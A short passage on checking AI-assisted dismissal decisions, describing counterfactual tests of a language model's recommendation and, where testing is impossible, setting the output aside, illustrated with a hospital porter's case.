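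Writing the second version doesn't require understanding the software's code, and anyone who writes it will see that the redundancy has to be withdrawn. That is a practical reason to draft the explanation before the decision takes effect. With a language model, the employer has to repeat both versions of the request many times and report how often each led to a recommendation to dismiss. Even then, the result shows only that a fact made a difference, not why.

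Sometimes neither the employer nor the vendor can run such a test. The approver should then say so, leave the output out of her reasons, and ask whether she would still dismiss the worker. At the hospital, the administrator would be left with two minor complaints about the porter. She could honestly write to him about those, but they would not justify dismissing him.
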